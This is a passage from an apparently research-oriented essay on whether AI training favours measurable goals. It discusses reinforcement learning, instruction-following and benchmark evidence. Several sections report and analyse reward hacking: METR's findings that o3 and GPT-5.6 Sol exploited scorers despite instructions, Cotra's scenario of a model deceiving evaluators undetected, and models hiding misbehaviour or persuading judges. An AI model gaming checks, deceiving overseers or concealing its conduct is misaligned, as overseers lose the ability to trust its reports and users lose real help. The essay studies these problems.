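Some specialized models use a much larger share of their compute in post-training than is usual. Cursor reported in *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) that post-training its coding model had used more compute than pretraining the base model. For the successor, Composer 2.5, Cursor said 85% of the compute went to "additional training and RL", a category that doesn't separate reinforcement learning from further imitation. These are a company's claims about its own coding products, and tests provide plenty of rewards for coding. They still differ from the general description in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which calls pretraining highly compute-intensive and post-training only moderately so.

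Kantrowitz (2026) reports in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* that Scale AI, which supplies training data to several large developers, now works mostly on reinforcement learning. Ord argues that companies could increase reinforcement learning so much only because they started from a very low base, and that such large increases will soon become impractical. Epoch AI replies that reinforcement learning has probably become much more efficient since OpenAI's first reasoning models.

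### Does it erode what imitation supplied?

Reinforcement learning could make a model better at scored tasks while narrowing what it learned from people. The chess experiments by Shen and colleagues are a partial test of this. They measured pass@1, the chance of solving a puzzle in one attempt, and pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds. Reinforcement learning raised pass@1 throughout, but for the larger models, pass@16 stayed nearly flat and sometimes fell slightly.

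Training can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@16. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving each of two puzzles in one attempt. Its pass@1 is 20% and its pass@16 is 97%. After training, it solves the first puzzle 95% of the time and never solves the second. Its pass@1 has risen to 47.5%, but its pass@16 has dropped to 50%, because the model no longer tries the moves that sometimes solved the second puzzle.

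On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes brought out correct moves that the model had almost never made, but it also reinforced wrong moves. It can therefore add behaviour that the model barely learned from imitation, while reducing some variety elsewhere.

More generally, Ord suspects that reinforcement learning brings only narrow gains. His essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that DeepMind's early game-playing systems usually got worse at learning one Atari game after training on another, and that its superhuman Go program couldn't have played tic-tac-toe. Those systems weren't pretrained on human text, so they are an imperfect guide to language models. The chess results don't settle the question, because pass@16 measures variety on the same task the model was trained on.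 To test for the kind of erosion that matters for the woman with weak kidneys, researchers could compare a model's medical advice before and after extended training on code.

### A real route or a weaker one?

Karpathy counts imitation among the "weaker means" left for tasks that nobody can verify. He is clearly right about board games. DeepMind's AlphaGo began by imitating human players, and AlphaZero later dropped that stage and became stronger by playing only against itself. Human examples are at best a good starting point for tasks that can be scored quickly and exactly.

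But a model can't practise on patients millions of times, as it can with a game. For advice like the doctor's, the alternative to imitation is often a reward based on patient satisfaction, which may be worse than no reward. Foster and colleagues give the usual case for imitation, that people can often demonstrate good behaviour easily even when designing a reward for it is hard. A model that gave anyone a careful doctor's advice at almost no cost would be a large advance on a goal that we have no good way to score.

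The same could work for Bob. A developer could collect conversations in which good teachers help people think through a decision, and train a model to continue them. But a skilled persuader's transcript can read much like a teacher's, and if the people choosing transcripts can't tell them apart, the model will learn from both.

Imitation therefore narrows the gap between measurable and hard-to-measure goals mainly by bringing both up to roughly the level of competent people. Reinforcement learning can then keep improving the measurable skills, while more examples of human advice mostly help the model give the same kind of advice more consistently. If so, Christiano's claim should have described AI progress poorly while pretraining was driving most of it, and should describe it better as companies spend more on reinforcement learning. Imitation also helps least with tasks that people do badly.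 For example, a model can copy thousands of careful doctors, but hardly anyone has a record of correctly predicting, years ahead, which policies will prevent crime.

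## Instructions that name goals the training never scored

A developer who can't score good advice or find enough examples of it for a model to copy could still ask the model for it. Suppose a company trains a model on thousands of kinds of tasks that a program or a judge can score, and each task comes with a request in plain words. These requests have little in common except that the model scores well when it follows them. If the model learns to follow requests in general, a user can write "Help Bob work out how he wants to vote, whichever way that turns out", and the model will pursue that goal even though nobody scored it in training.

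This decoupling argument separates the measure developers use in training from the goal the model pursues afterwards. It spells out Shah's expectation that deep learning models would come to do what people mean. If it is right, people can direct a model at hard-to-measure goals without first finding a way to measure them.

The training rule allows a model to pursue a goal that a request names but training never scored. Each update is proportional to (r − b) × ∇ log π(y | x), and the request is part of x. When training stops, the reward r and baseline b are no longer used and only π(y | x) remains, so the finished model's goal has to come from its weights and the request. *Two notions of a goal* similarly distinguishes the success metric that shapes an agent from the target state that the agent tries to bring about. In a model that stops learning before its release, the target state can differ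 from the success metric.

The argument holds only if the model understands the hard-to-measure goal, training has taught it to follow the request rather than seek a high score, and the skills it practised on scored tasks carry over to unscored ones.

### Understanding a goal and acting on it

Today's language models mostly understand the goals that instructions name, while older systems often did not. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) gives the example of an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The agent had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game represented, so it couldn't have known how people meant it to play. A language model can usually explain which of two messages to Bob informs him and which manipulates him.

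Pretraining also gives models concepts such as helpfulness and honesty very early. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that this makes those concepts more likely to shape the models' goals. But it accepts that a system can know what a word means without being motivated by it.

A model can also describe a goal accurately without being able to work out how to reach it. For example, it may correctly explain what it would mean for Bob to understand the election but be unable to predict which explanation he will remember in three months.

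### Two lessons with the same reward

A model trained on scored tasks could learn to do what the request says or to do whatever scores well. The two lead to different answers only when the score is wrong. When the score is right, both earn the same reward, so training on more such tasks doesn't favour either one.

For example, suppose a user asks what Alice has promised to do about the local hospital. She has promised to keep it open, but the rater who scores the answer is convinced that she plans to close it. The rater gives a low mark to a model that does what the user asked and reports her promise, and a high mark to one that does what scores well and says she will close the hospital.

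Under the GRPO formula, training on a flawed score reinforces gaming most strongly on tasks the model can't yet do honestly. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a programming task whose tests accept a certain shortcut, and one of the eight takes it. If the task is easy and the other seven attempts solve it properly, all eight pass and the update doesn't reinforce the shortcut. If the task is so hard that the other seven fail, the shortcut is the only success and gets an advantage of +2.65.

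If 5% of the problems in a training run as long as R1-Zero's had tests this thin, the model would encounter such problems about 16,600 times. The 5% figure is roughly in line with OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro.

A developer can add tasks on which a careful reviewer catches gaming and scores it 0. This raises the score of honest work relative to gaming, but the model could still learn the lesson "do what scores well, and avoid what reviewers catch".

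### Does a trained model want its reward?

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward strengthens whatever behaviour and thinking led to it, which doesn't make it the learner's goal. He was rejecting many people's expectation that reinforcement learning would produce systems that want reward for its own sake.

Turner imagines a person who presses a button whenever an AI system puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the system's habits of recognizing trash, picking it up and putting it away. Later the system may work out that the button causes these changes. But the presses never strengthened any thoughts about the button, so he sees no reason why the system would try to seize it.

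Training does select for models that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for everything that goes along with reward. If an agent is rewarded for reaching a goal that is the only red object around, training selects equally for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but it didn't produce people whose main aim is to pass on as many genes as possible.

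This helps the decoupling argument by removing the most direct reason to think a trained model must pursue a high score. But it doesn't show that the model will pursue the goal named in the request. Sounding confident and looking thorough also correlate with high scores. A model that learned to do those things wouldn't be pursuing reward in Turner's sense, but it still wouldn't reliably help Bob.

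The best reply to Turner is that language models are trained on text about exams, graders and software tests before they receive their first reward. Some of their attempts will therefore include a guess about what the checker accepts, and training strengthens such guesses whenever they lead to reward. Turner wrote that he had not yet analysed what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained language model.

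His argument is also about one family of algorithms, which includes PPO. *When is reward ever the optimization target* notes that the pseudonymous writer Gwern disagreed and argued that many reinforcement learning algorithms do make reward the target.

### Playing the training game

In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), Ajeya Cotra asks which behaviour would score best. She imagines a company called Magma that trains a model called Alex on a wide range of difficult tasks, mostly with human feedback. By the end of training, Alex understands its evaluators at least as well as a student who knows how a professor's politics affect the grading.

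These evaluators make systematic mistakes. When Alex knows better than they do, an honest answer gets less reward than the answer they expect. Cotra concludes that training pushes Alex towards "playing the training game", which means making its behaviour look as good as possible to the evaluators and knowingly disregarding their intent wherever that gets more reward. She describes a strategy and leaves the motive open, so Alex could play the training game without wanting reward in Turner's sense.

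In one of her examples, Alex could make Magma's supply chain more efficient from day to day, which evaluators notice, but less able to withstand rare, expensive shortages, which they are less likely to notice.

Magma can penalize every lie it finds, and Cotra expects that Alex would eventually pass every safety test the company could devise. The reward would still favour deception that the company can't detect. She reaches this conclusion by assuming, for the sake of argument, that the company tries to build the most powerful model it can, that its training method works, and that it takes only simple and obvious precautions.

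The best reply to Cotra is that honest work usually earns far more reward than gaming does. Suppose evaluators misjudge 2% of tasks, giving honest answers 0 and gamed ones 1. An honest model that succeeds at 70% of the other tasks has an average reward of 0.98 × 0.70 = 0.686. Learning to game the 2% would add 0.02, while raising its success rate on the other tasks to 75% would add 0.049. The model therefore has more to gain from doing the work better for most of its training, and it may form a habit of helping before it understands its evaluators well enough to fool them.

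This reply gets weaker as models improve. Once the model does 99% of the correctly judged tasks well, perfect work would add only 0.01, while gaming would still add 0.02. The reply is also weak for hard-to-measure goals, because evaluators misjudge work on them more often. If they misjudged 20% of conversations like the one with Bob, gaming would add 0.20.

### How far instruction-following carries over

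OpenAI's InstructGPT gave early evidence for the decoupling argument in 2022. OpenAI trained versions of GPT-3 on example answers and human rankings, almost all of them in English. The models could answer questions about computer code and sometimes follow instructions in other languages, although the training data contained very few such requests.

InstructGPT showed that instruction-following carries over to new subjects and languages, so a developer doesn't have to score every kind of request separately. But readers can judge a translated sentence or a summary of a program by looking at it, so this is weaker evidence that instruction-following carries over to goals whose results nobody can see in the answer.

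*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to produce the wider kind of generalization on purpose. During training, a label describes how the model's answer will be evaluated, so that the model can learn how good behaviour depends on the evaluation. The developer can then specify a stricter evaluation than any used in training. The paper tests this in two small experiments, one with subjective criteria and one with objective criteria, and presents the results only as initial evidence.

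The label for the conversation with Bob could describe an examiner who will test his understanding in three months, and nobody would have to hold the exam. But the model would never have seen such an examiner's marks, so it would have to infer from the label alone what the examiner would reward. The decoupling argument assumes that models can do this.

### Cheating when told not to

METR's tests provide the clearest evidence against the argument. In 2025 METR reported that leading models from several developers sometimes exploited flaws in the scoring of its programming and AI research tasks instead of solving them. OpenAI's o3 did this in 0.7% of its runs on one collection of tasks and over 43 times as often on another, perhaps because it could read the scoring code there. On one task, it eventually did so in every run.

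The model usually recognized what it was doing. When METR showed o3 one of its own plans for exploiting a scorer and asked ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, o3 answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, though, it consistently said its actions were what the user wanted.

METR then added different instructions to one task and ran each version 20 times. Telling o3 to solve the task as intended, or not to cheat, made almost no difference, and o3 still planned to exploit the scorer in most runs. It did so in 14 of 20 runs when the prompt said the task would help scientists with research that had real consequences. METR concedes that o3 may have recognized this scenario as contrived, or treated the tasks as a game that allowed unusual solutions. But people had attempted the same tasks with money at stake, and METR knew of only one who had cheated this way.

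*Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* compared five models in four scenarios, with another model as the judge. Of the five, o3 again gamed the task most, often after being told not to. Claude Opus 4 did it less than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the problem doesn't necessarily grow with every new model.

Models were still cheating in June 2026, when METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. The model's 50% time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR warns that the wording of a task and the surrounding prompts can also affect how often a model cheats.

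These results refute the strong version of the decoupling argument, that a model that understands a request will follow it. Their implications for requests like the one about Bob are less clear. METR's tests give no reward, so a model that cheats on them is probably repeating a habit that was rewarded in training. METR thinks its tests are more like the tasks developers use to train models to get high scores than the ones they use to train models to follow instructions. A request to help Bob doesn't come with scoring code, so it may not trigger the same habit.

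An instruction that names a goal the training never scored could trigger a different habit from the one it asks for. METR expects something similar wherever a judge gives the reward, because a model can learn to convince the judge instead of doing what the user wants. In conversation, that habit could turn into a habit of convincing the user.

METR also points out that researchers who make AI systems more capable can use fairly robust measures, such as how fast a program runs, while alignment researchers have fewer measures of that quality. If models exploit weak measures, they could speed up capabilities research much more than alignment research. Christiano described the same imbalance, which here would come from what the models aim at as well as from what they can do.

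### Changing the instruction during training

If rewarding a model for cheating teaches it to ignore requests, a developer could change the requests to ask for the cheating. Two 2025 papers, both called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested this idea.

Wichers and colleagues (2025) consider training examples in which the code works on the provided test case and fails on every other input. A model trained on these examples would normally learn to write such code. The researchers left the code unchanged but added an instruction to each prompt asking for code that works only on the provided test case. The instruction was absent when people later used the model. The idea is that the model learns to write such code only on request.

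Imitation normally makes an answer y more likely after the original prompt x, by following ∇ log π(y | x). With inoculation, the update follows

∇ log π(y | x′)

where x′ is the prompt with the added instruction. Take the simplest case, a model that chooses among a few complete answers. The push towards y is then proportional to 1 − π(y | x′). If the model would write the faulty code 5% of the time after the plain prompt, the push is 0.95. If the instruction raises this to 80%, the push is only 0.20, because the model already does most of what the example shows. This fits the way Wichers and colleagues choose an instruction: they try several on the untrained model and keep the one that best brings out the unwanted behaviour.

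They tested the method only on imitation. *Countdown-Code* (2026) applied it to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in a testbed where a loophole lets the model pass an arithmetic puzzle without solving it. Two small models used the loophole nearly 100% of the time while the prompt contained the inoculating instruction, and almost never after the researchers removed the instruction.

This is encouraging for the decoupling argument. The same rewarded behaviour can teach a model different lessons, depending on what the request said. A model that earns reward by cheating on an ordinary request learns to ignore part of that request. If the request allows the cheating, the model can earn the same reward while doing what it was told.

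But inoculation doesn't erase the behaviour. Tan and colleagues (2025) trained models on insecure code, which can make a model malicious in other ways too, and inoculated them with an instruction to be malicious and evil. The models then behaved well by default. The prompt "You are evil" easily brought the malice back, and prompts that only mentioned writing code, including "You write secure code", also brought it back to some degree.

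Later work has found other limits. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites evidence that the method only partly protects against gaming in reinforcement learning. It also cites a study that attributes part of the effect to using the same fixed prompt throughout training, regardless of what the prompt says. That part of the effect would not be evidence that the model understood the instruction.

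*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) proposes mixing clean examples into the training data, some with neutral or unrelated prompts and others with prompts that ask for the opposite of the unwanted behaviour. This is meant to narrow the range of prompts that trigger the unwanted behaviour and to keep the model from losing the traits the developer wants.

To write these instructions, the developer has to know what the reward wrongly encourages. That is easy when a puzzle has a known loophole. A developer who scores conversations by how well-informed Bob feels could also add "make him feel informed, whether or not he is" to the training prompt and leave it out after training. The model might then flatter only people who ask for it. The method helps less with flaws in the score that nobody has noticed.

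### Willing but less practised

A model that sincerely tries to help Bob may still not be very good at it. The chance that he gets good help is roughly

P(good help) = P(the model tries) × P(it succeeds, if it tries)

Suppose a model tries to do what the user wants 95% of the time, whatever the task. If it succeeds at 80% of the programming jobs it tries, users get good work 76% of the time. If it succeeds in half of the conversations where it tries to improve someone's understanding, users get good help about 48% of the time. Even if the model always tried, the second figure would rise only to 50%.

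Scored tasks taught the model some skills that should be useful to Bob, such as finding relevant passages, checking calculations and noticing contradictions. But those tasks gave it no practice in working out which of his misunderstandings matters most, or which explanation he will remember. For that, it relies mainly on what it learned by imitating people, who seldom found out whether their own judgments about these things were right.

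A developer needs to know whether a model lacks willingness or skill, because the remedies differ. Better instructions and fewer flawed scores can make a model more willing, but a model that lacks skill needs practice with feedback, which hard-to-measure goals lack. One possible test is to ask for the same advice twice, saying the second time that a specialist will check every claim. If the advice gets much better, the model could have done better the first time. If it stays the same, the model may lack the skill, or it may not believe that anyone will check.

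A model's willingness is harder to judge when its bad work leaves no obvious evidence. METR could find o3's cheating because it was visible in the code and the model often described it openly. A slightly one-sided explanation of Alice's policies is much harder to spot. METR also warns that if future models show far less misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol, they may only have learned to hide it.

Willingness is still valuable in a model with limited skill. A willing model can tell Bob what it isn't sure of, ask him what he already knows and suggest sources that disagree with it. It could also help researchers design a better test of voters' understanding.

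## Measured progress on checkable and uncheckable work

If machine learning favours measurable goals, AI should have improved faster at work that people can score quickly, cheaply and accurately than at other work. AI's rapid progress on benchmarks can't show whether it has, because, as Wei noted, benchmarks that are hard to verify tend not to become popular.

### What benchmarks leave out

The selection is easy to see in tests of whether AI can do AI research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists 15 well-known tests and demonstrations. A program or an AI judge scores the work against a narrow metric in twelve of them, and people review it in only three. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), a newer evaluation, uses 36 long research and engineering tasks, each with an automatic verifier. These tests show how fast AI is improving at checkable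 research but provide little evidence about research that is hard to check.

Lists of AI's successes are also biased toward work that is easy to check. Ding and colleagues observe that the clearest audited successes pair a model with an automatic verifier, as AlphaEvolve does. This may be because search works better with a verifier, but discoveries made without one are also harder to confirm, so they are less likely to be listed.

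When people measure uncheckable work, the results are noisy. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has twice had two separate committees review the same papers. According to Kirgis and colleagues, these experiments showed that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. Steady improvement in an AI system's papers would therefore take much longer to detect through peer review than through a test with an answer key. Developers can also submit many AI-written papers and report only the acceptances.

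Comparing progress on the two kinds of work also requires a common unit. Suppose a model's score on mathematics problems rises from 70% to 80%, and a judge who preferred its essays to a rival's 30% of the time now prefers them 60% of the time. These figures don't show which skill improved more. Researchers can avoid this problem by training the same model in different ways and giving every version the same tests, or by rating many kinds of work on one scale.

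### One model, several rewards

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a four-billion-parameter model that had only been pretrained. Each copy went through 60 rounds of reinforcement learning on 5,000 prompts, with the same algorithm. The prompts were competition mathematics problems, questions with known answers from many subjects, or ordinary chat requests. The reward came either from a verifier that checked the final answer or from Liu and colleagues' eight-billion-parameter reward model, which was trained on preferences and was never given a reference answer.

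They then gave every copy the same tests, including MATH500 (500 mathematics problems), HumanEval (short programming problems), and AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard (both open-ended requests). In the last two, an AI judge compares the model's answers with those of an older GPT-4 model. The scores are percentages.

| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
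| None (starting model) | – | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Many subjects | Verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Many subjects | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Some of the benefit of training on checkable tasks carried over to open-ended requests. Training on mathematics raised the AlpacaEval score by 25.6 points, although the reward had nothing to do with conversation. Training on chat raised it by 56.9 points, so the gain from mathematics was 45% as large. On Arena-Hard, it was 71% as large.

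Some of this was probably not a transfer of reasoning skill. The starting model had never learned to behave like an assistant, and a quarter of its Arena-Hard answers ran to the length limit. After mathematics training, only 3% did. Yin and colleagues also trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model that already followed instructions. Mathematics training raised its AlpacaEval score from 20.8 to 23.3, while chat training raised it to 35.1. The gain from mathematics training was therefore about 17% of the gain from chat training, a smaller share than for the first model. However, the Llama model also improved less at mathematics, so there was less improvement to carry over.

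A learned reward can also match a verifier on much checkable work. The model trained on chat did almost as well on MATH500 as the one trained on mathematics, although only 4.4% of its prompts were about mathematics or statistics. On harder competition problems, the model trained with the verifier scored slightly higher, at 14.3% against 11.7%. Part of that gap could be chance, since two runs of another setup differed by 1.5 points.

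These were short runs, and 1,000 chat prompts were enough for most of the gain in mathematics. The training may therefore have mostly brought out abilities the model already had from pretraining. DeepSeek's R1-Zero went through 10,400 updates, and a reward model might not remain as reliable as a verifier under that much optimization.

The experiment is also a small test of whether training on checkable work erodes other skills. When the model was trained on chat first and then on mathematics, its AlpacaEval score fell from 61.2 to 52.2, but its Arena-Hard score rose slightly, from 79.4 to 80.2.

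All the open-ended scores come from AI judges. When Gemini 3.8 Flash replaced Qwen2-72B as the judge, the AlpacaEval scores fell to 8.9 for mathematics training and 21.9 for chat training. Chat training still scored higher, so the result doesn't depend on a single judge, though both judges could be biased in a way that people aren't.

A bigger limitation is that the study's open-ended tasks can still be measured quickly. The reward model scores a chat answer almost immediately, and the tests ask another AI system a very similar question about which answer is better. None of the tests resembles finding out what Bob understands three months later. The study is good evidence that skill gained by training against one quick score carries over only partly to another. It seems likely that skill also carries over only partly to goals without any quick score, as Christiano's argument requires.

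### Worker ratings of ordinary tasks

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, used one scale to rate AI answers across many kinds of work. They took 6,648 tasks from O\*NET, the US government's database of what jobs involve, and wrote realistic examples that a model could answer in text. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated answers from 41 models, without being told that AI had written them. They gave 60,845 ratings from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant a manager could use the answer without edits.

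Across all models, 60% of answers scored at least 7, and 27% scored 9, meaning better than an average worker's answer. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models improved from about 60% to over 70% on tasks that take a person about an hour and a half.

The main question was whether AI progresses in sudden jumps. The team fitted the probability of a usable answer as

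P(usable) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀ T)))

where T is the time a person would need, in minutes. A one-hour task has a 63% chance of a usable answer and a ten-hour task 57%. In METR's data on software and research tasks, the slope is −1.08 instead of −0.27. With that slope, a model that succeeded at 63% of one-hour tasks would succeed at only 37% of ten-hour tasks. When the curve is steep, a better model can go from mostly failing to mostly succeeding at tasks of a given length within a short time. When it is flat, improvement is gradual and spread over tasks of every length.

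Mertens and colleagues think the difference may come from the tasks, since METR's tend to be more deterministic. The scoring may also contribute, because one bug can make a ten-hour program fail its tests, while a ten-hour report with one weak section may still earn a 7.

A flat curve is evidence against sudden jumps, but AI could improve gradually at everything and still improve twice as fast at checkable work. A comparison between occupations is more relevant, and it goes against the simplest version of the claim. Answers to computer and mathematical tasks were usable 55.6% of the time, compared with 61.5% for community and social service tasks. The computer tasks took longer on average, but based on the fitted curve, this explains less than a third of the difference. Newer models also improved by broadly similar amounts across most occupations.

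However, the survey probably understates progress on checkable work. Models had to answer in at most 700 words and couldn't run code or open files, which excludes most of what software agents have learned to do. The newest model in the survey dates from August 2025, before some of the recent growth in reinforcement learning.

The survey probably also overstates progress on hard-to-measure goals, because a worker's rating is a quick judgment. A social worker can say whether a plan for a troubled family looks sound, but not whether the family would be better off a year later. Developers already train models on human judgments of this kind, so the training partly rewards output that looks acceptable to an experienced reader. Mertens and colleagues do refute the idea that AI improves only where a program can check the result, but they don't measure whether advice that looks good works.

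### Research questions without an answer key

Kirgis and colleagues studied two research projects in much more detail. Researchers who had submitted two unpublished papers to NeurIPS supplied the papers' main research questions. One was about the structure and control of the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from what a model was trained on. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, and additional computing for experiments to write a paper on each question. The researchers then graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

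Both papers were rejected, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Yet the agents had done all the engineering. They repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced code to reproduce their results. Nine of the eleven colleagues who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

The agents' first hypotheses were also good and resembled the authors' own early ideas, but the agents showed poor judgment later. One planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. Both rejected promising ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data, and then wrote papers about negative results. One reviewer compared this to proving a general claim from a few examples.

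AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same problems before the human authors did. The agents' own review process never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, but the agents responded mainly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent. These reviews suggest that a judge could provide a useful reward for research, but both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would also have judged them correctly.

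The agents began with attractive claims but dropped them when the evidence didn't support them, so they didn't seem to be gaming their reviewers. The results therefore suggest that the agents lacked skill more than willingness.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written them, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Some of the team disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. A rerun of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software had most of the same failures, so the choice of agent probably doesn't fully explain them.

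The study also doesn't separate work that is hard to measure from work that is simply hard. Fixing a broken computing environment may be both easier to do and easier to check than choosing a decisive experiment. The original authors took months, and no human researcher was given six days and the same budget for comparison.

### Can models tell which research is worth doing?

Several later studies test research taste, the judgment of which questions and methods to pursue. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared over 90,000 proposals by six models with the work of human research communities. The models reached about 26% of the human level at matching the literature these communities cited and 18% at matching their ideas.

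Experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI gave the lowest ratings to those whose ideas no human paper shared. This gives some support to judging taste by whether a proposal matches other researchers' ideas, although a brilliant proposal might match nobody's. Compared with the human papers, the AI proposals were weakest in their expected chance of success and closest in presentation. A measurability gap would produce this pattern, because readers can judge presentation at once but can judge success only after an experiment. However, both reviewers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues complained that the papers were dense and unclear, so AI writing is not uniformly good.

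In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had six leading models propose small experiments based on recent papers, and a separate system attempted all 415 of them. AI auditors judged 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of those were also judged non-obvious and a real step beyond the original paper. A model's favourite experiment matched the auditors' favourite more often than a random pick did, but Kanke could not show that it was a better choice than the experiment the model had listed first.

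Some of the shortfall may come from missing information. In *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (2026), which covers 300 papers from six disciplines, four of the ten models scored roughly 20 to 33 without tools and 47 to 52 with a structured toolset.

These studies show that research taste is weak, but none measures how fast it is improving, so they don't show that it is falling further behind. Researchers are also looking for ways to train it. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) notes that the field lacks clear signals for learning and evaluation, and that earlier work used how quickly papers gain citations as a proxy. A model trained on that proxy might learn which topics are fashionable rather than how to judge research well.

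### The cost of making and the cost of checking

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* predicts a gap between checkable and uncheckable work based on costs rather than training. In its model, the cost of automating a task falls exponentially as computing and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the result falls much less, because it depends on people's time and experience and on how long feedback takes. The two costs divide work into four zones.

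| | People can afford to check it | People can't afford to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| Hard to automate | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

Suppose a consultant charges $400 for a report. An AI draft costs $100 this year, its price halves each year, and an expert charges $60 to check it. The checked draft costs $160 now and about $66 in four years, when checking makes up 91% of the cost. But if a proper check costs $500, a checked draft will always cost more than the consultant's report. A company can then pay the consultant or use the draft unchecked, and the paper predicts that competition will push many towards using it unchecked.

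The model also predicts that pay will fall for measurable tasks, however much training they require, and hold up better for unmeasured ones. It predicts a shortage of people able to check AI's work, because junior workers learn to judge work by doing the routine tasks that companies automate first.

These are consequences of the model's assumptions, not findings. The most disputable assumption is that checking stays expensive. Judges, rubrics and tests have already made some checking much cheaper, though according to the paper, AI checkers can share the blind spots of the systems they check. The example also treats the consultant's report as reliable, but many clients never check human advice either.

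The paper's "measurability gap" also differs from Christiano's. It is the difference between what AI agents can carry out and what people have the resources to check. That gap could widen even if AI improved equally fast at every kind of work, because there would be more output to check.

Employment figures don't yet provide a clear test. *Execution and Evaluation* (Gan, 2026) scored 19,265 O\*NET tasks by how much they involve producing a result and how much they involve judging one. White-collar occupations that involve more producing had slower job growth after 2022, but they had also grown more slowly in every period since 2012, so looking only at the years after ChatGPT could make an old trend look like an effect of AI. Most of the difference was between broad families of occupations rather than within them.

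### Data, investment and demand

Even a clear lead for checkable work could have other causes, such as the supply of data. People have published enormous amounts of code and many mathematics problems with answers. The study by Yin and colleagues counts somewhat against this explanation. They also tested an existing model trained with a verifier on 46 times as many prompts as their own small mathematics run. Its AlpacaEval score was 30.3, about the same as the score after their run. More checkable questions evidently didn't make up for a reward that didn't measure the quality of a conversation. But the study can't show how much the supply of text in pretraining matters, because the runs it compares started from the same pretrained model.

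Law helps separate the effects of measurability and data supply because published legal text is plentiful but the quality of legal advice is hard to check. In the survey by Mertens and colleagues, legal tasks had the lowest success rate of any job family, 49.8%. This result fits an explanation based on measurability better than one based on data supply. However, law is only one job family, with 600 ratings, and lawyers may be strict graders.

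Investment and commercial demand are also plausible causes. AI companies employ many programmers, sell to programmers and use their own coding tools, so they would have reason to improve coding even if it were hard to score. But they also badly want to automate AI research, and the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues still did much better on the checkable parts of a project than on the rest. R1-Zero made its largest reported gain on school mathematics competitions, though few customers pay for solutions to them.

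Investment and demand partly depend on measurability. A company can see within days whether spending on a checkable skill has paid off, so it can more easily justify spending more. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues that the first widely used AI products were chat, images and short pieces of code because people could check the output in seconds. If so, measurability caused some of the demand, and a study that compared only tasks with equal investment and demand would underestimate measurability's total effect.

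### A study that could separate them

A developer could test the explanations by taking 126 kinds of task that have no good automatic score and making 63 of them, chosen at random, checkable. For those 63, it would pay for tests, simulators or detailed rubrics and train a model on the scores. For the other 63, it would spend the same amount on examples by experts and train a model to imitate them. Both groups would use the same starting model and computing budget.

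Specialists who took no part in the training would then assess the results without knowing which method had produced them. Where possible, they would wait for the real outcome, such as whether a client's problem stayed solved. With 63 tasks per group, the formula for comparing two campaign scripts gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. Demand and earlier investment couldn't explain such a difference, because the lottery assigns tasks without regard to either. If the main problem were a lack of examples, the group with expert examples should do at least as well as the other.

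The developer should also record how much of each goal its new checkers capture. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open scientific problems, measures this by counting how many of the experts' criticisms a rubric addresses and how often the automatic verdict agrees with the experts on those criticisms. If tasks with better checkers improved more on the specialists' assessment, that would be further evidence that measurability was responsible.

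The lottery could include only tasks that someone can build at least a partial checker for. It would show how much a better measure helps, but not how far AI lags on goals that nobody can measure, even slowly.

A cheaper study would look for kinds of work that suddenly became checkable, then compare their progress before and after the change with progress on similar work. For example, proofs in ordinary language became checkable when DeepSeek trained a model to judge them. The timing of such changes wouldn't be random, however, because developers tend to build checkers where they already expect progress.

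## Persuading people and helping them find the truth

Coding and legal advice differ in so many ways that a gap between them is hard to explain. Persuading a person and helping that person work out what is true, the first pair in Christiano's table, are easier to compare. The same model can do either in a short text conversation, and researchers have now run large experiments on each.

### Training on changed minds

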